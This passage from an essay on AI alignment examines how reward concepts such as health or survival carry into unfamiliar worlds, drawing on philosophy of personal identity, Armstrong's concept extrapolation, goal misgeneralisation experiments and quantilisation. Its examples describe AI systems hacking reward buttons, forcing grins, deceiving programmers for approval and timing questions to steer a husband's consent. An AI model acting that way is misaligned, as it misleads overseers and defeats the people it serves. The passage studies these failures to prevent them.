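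The third step resembles the puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap, and some philosophers would reject it for that reason. They think a heap has an exact minimum size that nobody can discover, and they could say the same about survival. The combined spectrum also shows vagueness more than open texture. Doctors could remedy the vagueness by agreeing on an arbitrary threshold, such as half the cells. A threshold wouldn't help with the teletransporter, which preserves all of the memories but none of the matter.

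Cases in which one person becomes two create further trouble. In an early paper, Parfit discusses an operation that transplants the two halves of someone's brain into two bodies. If both patients wake up with the original person's memories, neither seems to have a better claim to be him, yet they are plainly not the same person as each other. Perry (1972) considers a similar case and is inclined to call both survivors the original person, while other philosophers find it almost as clear that we shouldn't. According to a post on the blog Practical Ethics, about one early embryo in 200 does split, producing identical twins, and there is no clear answer to whether the original embryo survives. The lack of an answer does no harm, since no one needs to decide whether to mourn the embryo.

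Parfit thinks we can do without an answer for adults too. In his view, what matters in survival is that someone in the future has the right psychological connections to us, such as memory and character, rather than that this person is us. These connections come in degrees. The family of the woman rebuilt from a preserved brain could therefore ask how much of what they loved has survived, instead of whether she is back, and the system could tell them.

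Some people already seem to think about survival this way. *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, by cryospherepress, found that 43% of respondents, who were people interested in being frozen for preservation, claimed to care as much about a digital copy of themselves in 200 years as about themselves today. The result baffled cryospherepress, and this group is hardly typical. The family still has to decide how much of her is enough to count as reviving her. If they give the machine a score of 1 for reviving her and 0 for anything less, they have to draw a line where Parfit thinks none exists, and the machine will act as if that line mattered a great deal.

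### Should we trust judgements on such cases?

In *Real People* (1988), the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes argued that these stories are worthless as evidence because they leave out the background that makes a concept usable. Suppose that people divided like amoebas. Before we could say who was who, we would need to know how often they divided, whether they could predict it, and how it affected marriage, property, promises and punishment. Our concept of a person developed along with those institutions. People who divided would live in a world very different from ours, and they might judge such cases using a different concept. Wilkes preferred to learn from real cases, such as patients with dementia or with a severed connection between the halves of their brain.

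Her objection is a good reason not to draw theories of the self from science fiction. It is less reassuring about strong optimisers, which could make those scenarios real. It also suggests that new institutions might eventually make unfamiliar cases easy. If people teletransported every morning, for example, they would soon settle who owned a traveller's house. But that would take time, and whoever instructs the optimiser has only the concepts of the world before the change.

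Edouard Machery makes a broader complaint in *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017). He argues that judgements about philosophers' favourite cases are unreliable because the cases are unusual, they separate properties that go together in everyday life, and irrelevant details of the story influence the verdict. People's answers vary with their background and with how the case is presented, so Machery recommends that we suspend judgement.

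A strong optimiser would also tend to produce those unusual combinations of properties. If Machery is right, asking people about such cases in advance may give poor guidance. But a judgement is unreliable in the ordinary sense only if it can be wrong, as an eyewitness's can. On the decision view, there may be no truth about the teletransporter for people to get wrong. Their answers can still be unstable, but that is a different problem, and better judges wouldn't fix it.

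### An answer that nobody knows yet

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the main rival view in the 1970s. They argued that some words refer to whatever has the same underlying nature as the things people first applied them to, even if nobody knows what that nature is. In 1750 people knew nothing about hydrogen, yet their word "water" already referred to H₂O. If a traveller had brought home a liquid that looked and tasted the same but differed chemically, it wouldn't have been water, although no one could have told at the time. On this view, a new case can have a right answer that people discover later.

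In one of Waismann's examples, a substance passes every known test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. He thought that we would then have to modify our definition of gold. A follower of Kripke and Putnam would instead count the protons in its atoms to find out whether it was gold. They could also ask whether Waismann's giant cat had cat parents and cat DNA. If it did, it would still be a cat, but one with an unusual disease.

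Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this theory, but point out several limits. It works only in worlds enough like ours, and biologists don't try to define species for every imaginable world. It is also unclear what makes a word refer to an underlying nature, or who has to intend that it does. And people classify things for different purposes, so a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce while a botanist groups them with oranges. Putnam accepted that a property's importance depends on our interests, though he gave most weight to scientific ones.

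The theory works quite well for single diseases such as tuberculosis, since a patient who carries the bacterium without coughing is still infected. But health as a whole may be more like jade, which Putnam noted is two different minerals with one name. If good functioning, freedom from pain and the ability to cope have different underlying causes, no discovery will show that "health" referred to one of them all along.

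The word "revival" covers several questions, and the theory applies to some of them. Whether a preserved brain still holds a woman's memories is a question of fact. According to Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead*, 70% of the neuroscientists surveyed agreed that a memory leaves a lasting physical record, though they reached no consensus about which feature of the brain stores it. Whether she is conscious after the procedure presumably also has a right answer.

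The question of whether the rebuilt woman is the same person has a hidden answer only if persons have a suitable underlying nature. If persons are animals of a certain species, for example, she isn't the woman who died, because her new body isn't the same animal. Parfit (2012) uses the teletransporter again in *We are not human beings* to resist this view. Even if biologists agreed that the animal had died, relatives who cared about the woman's memory and character might reasonably reply that their question wasn't about the animal.

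The theory applies least to quality of life. Pain may have an underlying nature that science could discover, and a system could then recognise it in a rebuilt nervous system. But no sample of good lives fixes the meaning of "quality of life" the way a lump of metal fixes the meaning of "gold", and someone who knew how pain works wouldn't know from that how many years of life to give up to avoid it.

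### How far people agree

If unprecedented cases had obvious answers, informed people would presumably give the same ones. For *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take a survey in late 2020, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. They asked what happens to someone who goes through the teletransporter or whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation. They also asked about the *experience machine*, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives its user any experiences she likes while she floats in a tank. The response counts for each question come from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*.

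| Question | Answers | Survival / would enter | Death / wouldn't enter | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter | 1,575 | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Mind uploading | 1,016 | 27% | 54% | 19% |
| Experience machine | 1,642 | 13% | 77% | 10% |

The percentages include people who only lean towards an answer. A 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, reported in Preposterous Universe's *Who Are You?*, also found no majority on the teletransporter, with 36% for survival and 31% for death. Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing the two surveys' figures directly, because the later survey covered a broader group and counted answers differently. The question was only a few words long, so respondents could also have had different machines in mind.

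*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that over 80% of philosophers took a side on whether mind uploading is survival or death, while 4% chose "no fact of the matter" and 5% found the question too unclear. This is awkward for the decision view, since few said that the question lacked an answer. But someone who takes a side may be stating how they would extend the word "survival", and the survey did not distinguish this from a belief about a hidden fact.

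Part of the disagreement about uploading is probably factual. Among philosophers who answered a separate question, 44% favoured the view that personal identity depends on psychology, yet only 27% thought that someone would survive an upload. Some may doubt that a computer could be conscious, in which case nobody would be there to be the same person. The teletransporter avoids this doubt because the traveller on Mars has an ordinary living brain. It is therefore the better test of whether the concept of survival determines an answer, and opinion about it is also more evenly divided.

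In *The Self and the Future* (1970), Bernard Williams described much the same procedure in two ways. When he described it as two people exchanging bodies, readers tended to think that each person went with his memories. When he described a man being told that he would lose all his memories and then be tortured tomorrow, readers tended to think that the man had every reason to be afraid. In *Intuitions about Personal Identity* (2010), Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno found that framing also affected the answers of people without philosophical training. When asked directly what survival requires, however, people mostly mentioned psychological features.

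In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018), Sara Weaver and John Turri reported that many people will also say one person continues to exist as two people at once, which most philosophers consider contradictory.

Evidence from real illness may be more useful, as Wilkes would expect. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of people with progressive brain diseases. Changes in a patient's moral character did most to make relatives feel that she was no longer the same person, while memory loss had no measurable effect. This suggests that the stroke patient who stopped caring for her husband would be more likely to seem a different person to her family than a patient who forgot her wedding. But relatives who say "she's not the same person" may mean only that she has changed greatly, since they would still expect her to inherit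 her mother's house.

The philosophers' disagreement doesn't prove indeterminacy, since followers of Kripke and Putnam could say that half of the philosophers are wrong about the teletransporter. But when people know every physical detail of a case and still disagree after decades of argument, it is hard to say what discovery could settle it. Whatever the source of the split, a system told to keep people alive can't avoid the teletransporter question by following the majority, because there isn't one.

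Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. The fact that 77% of philosophers would stay out of the experience machine may partly reflect a preference for the life they already have, rather than a firm verdict on a strange, artificial kind of happiness. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all their lives. Roughly half of those who were told nothing about the life outside wanted to stay.

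### Revising a concept on purpose

If extending a concept takes a decision, people could try to make that decision well. *Conceptual engineering* is the deliberate assessment and revision of concepts. In the 2020 survey, 39% of philosophers counted it among the most useful philosophical methods, while 21% rejected it. Astronomers did something similar in 2006 when they voted on a definition of "planet" that left out Pluto. They had found other bodies like Pluto in the outer solar system, but this did not settle whether to add several planets or remove one.

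The philosopher Sally Haslanger asks what purpose a concept should serve, and then which definition would serve it best. In a paper from 2000, she proposed defining "woman" partly by social subordination on the basis of perceived sex, to help people identify and fight injustice. Critics replied that a queen whom nobody subordinates would not count as a woman. Haslanger could accept this result, because her definition may serve its purpose even if it misclassifies someone by ordinary standards.

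The critics' reply raises an older problem. In 1963 P. F. Strawson objected to Rudolf Carnap's plan of replacing everyday concepts with more exact scientific ones. Someone who wishes he understood the human heart, Strawson remarked, doesn't want a physiology textbook. Even an excellent one would change the subject. If a revised concept differs enough from the old one, people who use it are no longer answering the question they began with.

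Herman Cappelen offers a partial answer in *Fixing Language* (2018). He argues that a topic can stay the same while the meaning of a word changes somewhat, because we distinguish topics less finely than meanings. Two people can both be talking about marriage even if only one applies the word to same-sex couples. This seems right, but it sets no exact limit on how far a meaning can change, and Cappelen doesn't claim that it does. People may also have to decide whether a revision keeps the topic.

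Huber's proposal to define health as the ability to adapt is a revision of this kind, and a doctor who uses it to help someone live with diabetes is probably still talking about health. Suppose that a machine adopts the definition, leaves the pneumonia patient in bed and trains her to cope cheerfully with breathlessness. Her family asked for health in the old sense and would say that the machine had changed the subject. They would have much less reason to complain if they had agreed to the new definition beforehand, without the machine influencing their choice.

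Cappelen is pessimistic about how much control anyone has over meanings, since they depend on many speakers and on facts about the world. This lack of control can be a safeguard, because an odd definition of "health" usually fails to catch on. But engineers who write an objective for a powerful system do not need other people to accept their definition. They can put it into effect on the day the system starts, while everyone else goes on using the word as before.

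## The case that extending concepts is a skill that can be built

If words don't settle new cases by themselves, people have to extend them, and some do it better than others. Armstrong gives the example of a child who grows up in a stable society and learns to be "well-behaved". In early adolescence she typically discovers that what is lawful can differ from what is good, and she then has to work out how to behave. Most people manage this without defining either word. Armstrong thinks they are using a skill that engineers could build into a machine.

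On AXRP, Armstrong also gives a historical example. In 1776 the American Declaration of Independence held that all men are created equal, though its signers had no plan to let women vote. Armstrong traces the suffragettes' cause fairly directly to that sentence, and counts this as a successful extrapolation of a moral value. The example shows that people can extend a value a long way without disaster. It is weaker evidence of skill, because we judge the result by the values it produced, and many of the signers would have called it a mistake. Armstrong accepts that whether someone has extended a value well is itself a value judgement, which people also have to extend.

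He doesn't think that a true set of human values exists for a machine to find. So no theory guarantees that the method will work or that it will fail, and he regards the question as mainly experimental.

### Models and refinements

Engineers who want to build this skill need a precise account of what it means to carry a concept from one model of the world to another. Armstrong describes a model as *M* = (*F*, *E*, *Q*):

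- *F* is a set of features.
- *E* is the set of environments, meaning the situations in which the model is supposed to hold.
- *Q* is a probability distribution that gives the chance of some features given others.

In the simplest model of a gas, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas. The environments are ordinary conditions, and *Q* is the ideal gas law, which determines any one of the features from the other three.

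A second model *M*\* = (*F*\*, *E*\*, *Q*\*) *refines* the first if it covers every situation the first covers and predicts at least as well. A function *q* maps a situation in the new model to one in the old model by dropping the extra detail. For example, a better gas law also accounts for the space the molecules occupy, which differs from gas to gas. A litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure are one situation in the old model but two in the new one, and *q* maps both to the same old situation.

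Armstrong studies the step from one imperfect model to the next because people rarely need more than that. In 1968, for example, doctors had to decide when to count patients on ventilators as dead, but they could leave the question of rebuilt brains to later doctors.

Suppose an AI has a reward *R* that scores situations in the old model. A *refactoring* of *R* is a reward *R*\* in the new model that gives the same scores wherever the models overlap, so that *R*\*(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*)) for each situation *e* in the new model that corresponds to one in the old model. Refactorings can still give different scores to situations that the old model didn't cover. The reward carries over cleanly if there is essentially one simple refactoring, and it splinters if there are several simple ones whose scores differ.

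In the sorting factory, an easy case, an AI at first knows only about colour, and its reward is the number of red objects. Then it learns about shape and texture. As long as every red object is a smooth cube, it would get the same total by counting red objects, cubes or smooth objects, or by taking any weighted average of the three. A red, furred cube, however, scores 1 under the first two rewards, 0 under the third and 2/3 under an equal average. Nothing in the AI's training favours one of these answers.

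Extra detail doesn't always cause trouble. If the AI learns to distinguish red from reddish purple, and the reddish-purple objects are smooth cubes too, all the simple ways of extending the reward still agree.

The definition has to require simplicity, because otherwise every new object would splinter every reward. For example, "count red objects except the one that arrived this morning" also agrees with the old reward about every earlier object. Armstrong has no exact standard for simplicity and jokes about the "weaselly terms" in his own definition. Simplicity also depends on the features the model uses. A rule about staying near normal temperatures is simpler in a model that already has "distance from the normal temperature" as a feature.

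The order in which the AI learns things also matters. An AI might leave the factory knowing only about colour, meet red balls and blue cubes, and go on counting red objects. If it learned about shape later, its reward would look like a plain count of red objects. An AI that had known about shape in the factory would have seen that the reward might equally be for cubes. Each of the first AI's steps was natural, but the ambiguity disappeared along the way. Similarly, a long series of small, reasonable extensions of the concept of health might lead to a result that nobody would have accepted in one step. Armstrong therefore wants an AI to compare each new model directly with the situations it was trained on.

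Koen Holtman, who has modelled similar failures, objected that Armstrong was conflating the two sources of splintering, changes in the world and changes in a system's own model. Engineers can try to prevent the first by controlling the system's surroundings and the second by controlling what it may revise. Armstrong replied that lessons about one might apply to the other, and that he was most interested in what an agent could do once it suspected a problem. Holtman agreed that at that point the remedies for both might be much the same.

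Holtman also asked how an agent would find out that people had begun to split the meaning of a moral word they had long used, and what it should do next. An AI that monitored only its own features could miss such a change.

### Keeping several meanings

In Armstrong's method, the AI first generates several candidate meanings that fit its training data. It then chooses between them, asks people, or acts in a way that does reasonably well on all of them.

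Suppose an AI is trained on videos of happy people. The goals "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people" both fit this data, and the second fits slightly better because it describes exactly what the AI was shown. Armstrong believes an AI with a good model of the world would still easily find the first, because happy people explain the videos far better than share prices or the moons of Jupiter do. He says he hasn't proved this. He thinks most of the problem is solved once the right meaning is among the candidates. He also thinks people overestimate how much his method relies on asking humans, which he calls a stopgap for current systems.

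Another of his examples shows how an AI can find new interpretations of its reward as it learns. The AI talks to people, who afterwards click a button to say whether they are happy or disappointed with the conversation, and it gets a reward of 1 for each "happy". It learns that people who start in a good mood click "happy" more often, which improves its predictions but gives it no reason to doubt what the reward is for. Then it notices that people who click "happy" nearly always smile, so the reward might be for clicks or for smiles. The difference has no practical effect until the two stop occurring together, which could happen if someone smiles and leaves without clicking, a bored person clicks at random, or the AI finds a way to produce one without the other.

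Learning more can also remove a conflict between goals. Armstrong imagines an AI that works as both a police officer and a social worker, with rewards for enforcing the law and for making people happy. The two never conflicted in training, so the AI hasn't learned what to do when they do. If it later forms the concept of its programmers' approval, it may see both rewards as cases of a more general goal, winning that approval, which still applies when the two conflict. This would help when the programmers have a view about the conflict. But it would also give the AI a reason to win their approval by deceiving them, so the new concept would need the same scrutiny as the old ones.

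Some candidates are hard to generate because the feature that matters never varied in training. If every happy person and every sad person in the data was a living human, nothing in the data rules out replacing all humans with cheerful robots. Programmers can add robots as negative examples only if they think of that case.

### How far the candidates conflict

Armstrong proposes a number for how badly a reward has splintered. Each candidate reward *r* first receives a weight

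*f*(*r*) = exp(−*d*(*r*, *R*) − *c*(*r*)),

where *d* measures how far *r* departs from the scores in the training data and *c* measures how complicated *r* is. Candidates that fit well and are simple to state get the most weight. Let *m*(*r*) be the highest score that the AI could expect if it pursued *r* alone. The measure is

*S* = Σ *f*(*r*) *m*(*r*) − *m*(Σ *f*(*r*) *r*).

The first term is the weighted sum of each candidate's best achievable score. The second is the best score the AI can achieve on the weighted mix of candidates using one course of action for all of them. *S* can't be negative, because no course of action can beat a candidate's best achievable score.

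Take "clicked happy" and "smiled", with a weight of 0.5 each, and an AI with three options.

| Option | Clicks | Smiles | Weighted mix | Clicks × smiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: get clicks only | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B: get smiles only | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| C: hold a good conversation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 |

Each candidate's best score is 10, so the first term is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. Option C has the best score on the mix, 6, so *S* = 10 − 6 = 4. If the AI had a fourth option that scored 10 on both candidates, the second term would also be 10 and *S* would be 0. Armstrong suggests that the AI treat its reward as splintered once *S* passes some threshold.

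The result depends on what the AI can do as well as on what the instruction means. Suppose a weak AI can only be more or less pleasant, with options that score (3, 3) and (10, 10). Then *S* = 0. A stronger AI can also hack the buttons for a score of (18, 0), or paralyse people's faces into grins for (0, 18). Each candidate's best score rises to 18, while the best score on the mix is still 10, so *S* = 8. The two meanings haven't changed, but the AI can now satisfy one without the other. In this respect the measure fits the bleak argument, because the ambiguity it measures grows with the AI's power.

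*S* also depends on the units. If the smile scores are multiplied by ten, option B scores (0, 100) and option C scores (6, 60). The first term becomes 55, the best score on the mix becomes 50, and *S* = 5. This is close to the old value, but the best option for the mix is now B, which gets no clicks. Anyone using the measure first has to decide how many smiles are worth one click, and nobody has agreed on such a rate for the parts of health.

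A low value of *S* doesn't prove safety either, because if the right meaning is missing from the list, the remaining candidates may agree perfectly and all be wrong. Holtman made a similar point about measures of uncertainty in general, saying that they are good at preventing many kinds of failure but that nobody should expect them to catch every one. Armstrong replied that he saw detection as a matter of degree.

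### Choosing an option that every candidate can accept

An AI that finds a conflict could act conservatively by choosing an option that is acceptable under every candidate. One way is to maximise the sum of the natural logarithms of the scores, which ranks the options in the same order as multiplying the scores. Options A and B each have a product of 0, so their sums are minus infinity. Option C has a product of 36 and a sum of about 3.58, so the AI chooses C and holds a good conversation.

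C also ranked first under the ordinary weighted mix, but it wouldn't have if it had scored only (4, 4). The mix would then have been 4 for C and 5 for each of the extremes. C would still have ranked first using logarithms, because its product would have been 16 and theirs 0. Changing the units doesn't affect the logarithmic ranking either, since multiplying every smile score by ten multiplies every product by ten.

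In the video example, Armstrong expects this rule to produce many videos and many happy people. He thinks it suits human values because people usually care less about each further unit of something they already have (diminishing returns). Few people could say how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but almost any answer would lead to a world with both art and people.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, doubted that the AI would have such a convenient list of candidates. Suppose Filan wants a high bank balance. Everything he has done so far also fits a preference for a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain (a public record of transactions) reaches a certain length, and a low balance after that. Once it reaches that length, the two candidates are directly opposed and no compromise is possible. Because the blockchain is always growing, the AI would constantly face candidates like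 this.

Armstrong had several answers:

- If Filan's preference were going to reverse, his behaviour should already contain some sign of it.
- A reversal is no more likely than a sudden doubling, and such odd possibilities tend to cancel out.
- Most people, if asked, would say that they don't want their values to reverse for no reason, and an AI can use this as evidence.

Filan pressed Armstrong on how to put this into code. Armstrong suggested scoring each candidate on several criteria, such as simplicity, a lack of sudden reversals, and agreement with people's views about how their values should develop. He acknowledged that programmers who pick such criteria build some of their own values into the system.

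These answers seem good enough for the blockchain case, because everyone already knows that the blockchain's length is irrelevant. An AI that reversed Filan's preference would be misgeneralising. Opposed candidates are harder to dismiss when both have evidence behind them. Under the stroke patient's old priorities, a return to her former self might score +10 and her present life −10, while under her new priorities the scores would be reversed. An equal mix gives 0 to both, and logarithms can't be used because negative numbers have no real logarithm. Armstrong concedes that conservative mixing doesn't really work for strictly opposed values, and he calls it a placeholder for a better method.

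### Experiments with coins and faces

Researchers can test the first stage, generating candidates. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, then put the coin in random places. The agents tended to miss it and run to the end of the level, as if they had learned "move right" instead of "get the coin". However, they missed it less often than an agent that ignored the coin completely would have.

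Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on levels where the coin was sometimes in a random place. The more often this happened, the less the agents misgeneralised. Researchers at DeepMind repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. So trainers can easily fix the failure if they know which feature to vary. Armstrong wants a method for cases where they don't know this.

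*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a general method for producing candidates. A classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand could be sorting by animal or by background. The method first trains several classifiers to fit these labelled pictures while giving independent answers on a second, unlabelled set. If that set includes cows on sand, one classifier can learn to sort by animal and another by background. A person then labels a few of the new pictures, and the method keeps the classifier that gets them right. One labelled picture of a cow on sand would be enough to decide between these two.

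Lee, Yao and Finn report substantially better performance on data that don't determine which rule is right. They describe their method's requirements as modest, since it needs only unlabelled pictures from the new setting and a few labels. That is surely right for animals in photographs, but the requirements are demanding for strong optimisation, because the unlabelled examples have to come from the new world before the system acts there, and somebody has to know the correct labels.

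Aligned AI's HappyFaces benchmark tests the same ability. Its pictures show smiling faces with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". Armstrong intended it as a toy version of wireheading, since an AI that could edit the text could write "happy" on any face. An AI that does well on the benchmark distinguishes the word from the expression and produces a classifier for each. Armstrong said in 2022 that his team had managed this with fairly standard training methods, and he invited others to do better.

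The work taught him that the candidate extensions depend on the unlabelled data. In a still simpler task, each labelled picture shows two digits, one above the other, and both are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But a program could use any part of either digit, such as the upper left curve of a zero, so there are hundreds of possible features. The unlabelled pictures show which of them matter. If many have a zero above a one, the useful division is between top and bottom. If they include digits cut in half and recombined, it is between left and right. A concept's possible extensions therefore depend on which of its features happen to occur separately in the world, and a strong optimiser would influence that too.

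Aligned AI returned to the game in *CoinRun* (2023), whose subtitle describes the work as solving goal misgeneralisation. A standard agent, trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels that always had the coin at the right end, got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A crude program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 points may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind the agent.

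The company claims that its agent, ACE (for "algorithm for concept extrapolation"), overcomes the problem without any reward information from the new levels. That claim should be judged against these comparison figures, because an agent that learned nothing about coins would still collect more than half of them. Aligned AI ran the test itself, and Armstrong mentioned no outside replication when he cited its results on such challenges in August 2026. He wrote that, to his knowledge, no other approach had matched them. Even a confirmed result would concern only misgeneralisation, since everyone who plays CoinRun knows that the goal is to get the coin.

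Some of the image tests have become less informative. An old machine learning story describes a classifier that seemed to recognise tanks but had learned to recognise cloudy days. Aligned AI recreated the task, and Armstrong reports that ACE separated tanks from darkness. He adds that a well-trained image model could probably do this too now, because it has seen so many pictures of tanks and forests. In his view, that shows only that the training data now covers the test. Future benchmarks will have to control for what a system has already been trained on.

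### Asking people, and choosing their answers

When an AI's candidates conflict, it can ask a person. Armstrong suggests that it look for the question that best separates highly weighted candidates that are hard to satisfy together. In the clicks and smiles example, it might ask about a person who smiled and then left.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks well of concept extrapolation and is cautiously optimistic that an AI could detect when its candidates conflict. He is much less sure what should happen next. With pictures, the AI can print a few and ask a person to sort them. But a more advanced AI might find that two hugely complicated abstract concepts have separated, and people might not have a word for either. Programmers could make the AI want to find out what people mean and let it work out how to ask. Byrnes points out that asking would then no longer safeguard that part of the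 AI's motives, because its usefulness would depend on those motives already being good.

To ask an honest question, the AI also has to choose which details to include. Armstrong observes that a list of the future positions of every atom would be accurate and useless. The AI has to summarise, and in unfamiliar situations it is hard to tell which details are essential. If a plan would affect insects, the AI has to decide whether to mention their suffering, and whether to explain how it concluded that they can or can't suffer. The AI also can't simply avoid putting any pressure on people. If a child is about to die and there is no time to explain, her parents would want to be told bluntly what to do, but they would not want the AI to have arranged the emergency.

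Armstrong's most serious worry about letting an AI ask people questions is that it could choose its own goal and have them sign off on it. This could happen if the AI can choose between two questions that would lead to very different rewards, and can predict the answers.

The stroke patient's husband shows how this might work. Suppose a system scores 10 if he accepts that it has restored his wife to health, and 4 if he doesn't, because months of further work would follow. If it asks him just after he has seen her clean scans, there is a 90% chance he accepts. If it asks after he has spent an evening with her, the chance is 10%. Asking after the scans gives an expected score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, while asking after the evening gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The system can therefore raise its expected score without lying to him, by choosing when to ask.

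Armstrong proposes teaching the AI which questions are manipulative. People would label a set of examples, and the AI would prefer questions that resemble the acceptable ones. It could also propose new examples for people to label, but then it would be choosing those questions too. A sufficiently capable AI could eventually get any answer it liked using only questions that count as honest by the standards it had learned, and it could have steered those standards as well. At that point, Armstrong writes, "there's nothing that we can teach the AI", because it already knows each lesson people could give, or knows that it could have obtained the opposite one. It would have to complete its values by its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution.

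If the husband has no settled view for the questions to uncover, whoever designs the interview makes the choice. People could at least make that choice openly, by fixing the procedure before the system can predict which answer would favour it.

### The programme of 2026

The programme that Armstrong set out in August 2026 builds on this work. He divides the ways a system can generalise into three. In *naive* generalisation, it applies its existing categories wherever it finds itself. In *guided* generalisation, people watch it and correct it, so the skill is really theirs. In *explicit* generalisation, the system extends concepts robustly by itself, and human oversight helps but isn't essential. Armstrong wants the last of these, in three stages that he thinks would each be useful alone:

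1. **Recognise value-relevant novelty.** Almost every situation is new in some way, so the AI has to notice when the new part bears on its values, and stop.
2. **Select the concepts that bear on the case.** With the right concepts, it can ask a question that lets a person understand what is at stake.
3. **Reach a verdict and revise it.** The AI weighs the concepts, criticises its own answer, takes in outside views and goes round again, with less and less need for help.

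Armstrong thinks that language models already discuss concepts well once they have the right ones, and that the difficulty lies mostly in the first two stages. His test with a disguised chicken was meant to show this. He takes the process partly from research by the psychologist Gary Klein and others on how experts make sense of confusing situations. Experts often notice that something is wrong before they can put it into words, so Armstrong doubts that training on transcripts of good moral reasoning would be enough, though he expects them to help with the third stage. He has declined to publish all the details of his approach.

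A commenter asked how anyone would verify that such an AI's actions met its moral goals. Armstrong answered that the guarantee would come from the design. He said that with a good theory of generalisation, engineers could test, and to some extent prove, that an AI extends human values at least as well as any human would. This standard is clear where people agree, as they do about the coin, but less clear for the teletransporter, on which philosophers are split, or for cases where a change of wording changes people's answers. An AI that faithfully copied the human skill might also change its answers with the wording.

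Armstrong hopes the programme will eventually lead to what he calls *pre-aligned* AI, whose morality improves as its knowledge does. Such an AI would have two linked concepts of a human being, one for describing the world and one for deciding whom to care about, and both would improve as it learned more about people. A fraudster might at first persuade it that working on his phishing emails was ordinary copy-editing. As it learned more, it would realise that real people were losing their savings, so he could keep using it only by keeping it ignorant. The example is persuasive because fraud is plainly wrong once the facts are known. More facts would help less with an imperfect digital copy of a person, because an AI could know everything about how the copy works and still have to decide whether to care about it.

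Descriptive and moral concepts also differ in what may happen to them when they stop being useful, as with vitalism and suffering. In Armstrong's formal version of this difference, an AI that generalises empirically has to replace its old features with new ones that still let it plan and act, and an AI that generalises values must also replace its old goal. Exploration might teach an AI in a boat-racing game that it scores most by going round in circles for ever, but exploration alone would not teach it that nobody wanted this. One clue, Armstrong suggests, is that a candidate goal that suddenly becomes very easy to achieve is probably a poor proxy.

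The contrast isn't absolute, since people do give up values. One reader of his early work mentioned honour, which has split into several narrower ideas, and few people now would duel over any of them. But people gave up duelling because they came to think it was wrong, not because they could predict events without the idea of honour.

Armstrong acknowledges an unwelcome consequence of this argument in *Value generalisation theory of change*, the practical half of which he posted on 31 August 2026. To carry a goal safely into a new model of the world, an AI has to understand how the features around that goal are connected and how it could change them. A method that does this for "prevent suffering" would also do it for "make money" or any other goal. The work would therefore make AI systems more capable, but he expects progress in capabilities to do little for values. He intends to look for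 a version without this side effect but isn't optimistic. One commenter doubted that the research would improve capabilities much. If so, it would be safer, but this would also suggest that it is less powerful than he hopes.

Armstrong concludes that starting early is better, while AI systems are weaker and easier to correct. He also favours a company over an academic project, partly because a company can keep dangerous results private. An independent ethics board would own the company's inventions and could block their use. He admits that the board would have no real power if the employees were ready to leave for a partner organisation that would let them continue, and he cites OpenAI as the precedent.

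## The case for keeping the optimiser on familiar ground

Armstrong wants machines that can carry a concept like health into situations nobody has encountered. A more cautious approach is to keep machines out of those situations. We don't need a definition of health that covers every possible world if the system never creates a world where the ordinary definition fails. If a machine could do only roughly what doctors do, the pneumonia patient's family could safely ask it to restore her to health.

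On this view, concepts could still change, but slowly. Each system would have a limited task, and people would decide on any large change. They would extend their concepts as new cases arrived, just as a hospital could after treating a single stroke patient.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical reason for such restraint in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of this kind causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. An incompetent agent is much safer, because a robot with an untrained neural network falls over, while a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary score could rearrange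 the world.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces valuable results. A hospital couldn't learn the right amount from the proof. The proof also covers only fixed objectives, whereas people who extended their concepts slowly would revise the objective as they went.

### Choosing from what people already do

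Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed *quantilisation*. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the treatment plans doctors write, weighted by how often they write them. The system ranks these plans by its own objective and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 1, it imitates the doctors. As *q* approaches 0, it comes closer to picking the highest-scoring plan that any of them might write.

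MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes an AI meant to reduce cancer rates, which it could do by spreading some other fatal disease. A maximiser would choose that plan if the plan scored highest, but a quantiliser would be unlikely to, because people hardly ever propose such a plan.

The guarantee follows from how the system samples. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution, and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantiliser. The quantiliser drops the lower-scoring actions and scales up the rest, so *Q*(*a*) is never more than *D*(*a*)/*q*. If *h*(*a*) is the harm from an action, and is never negative, then

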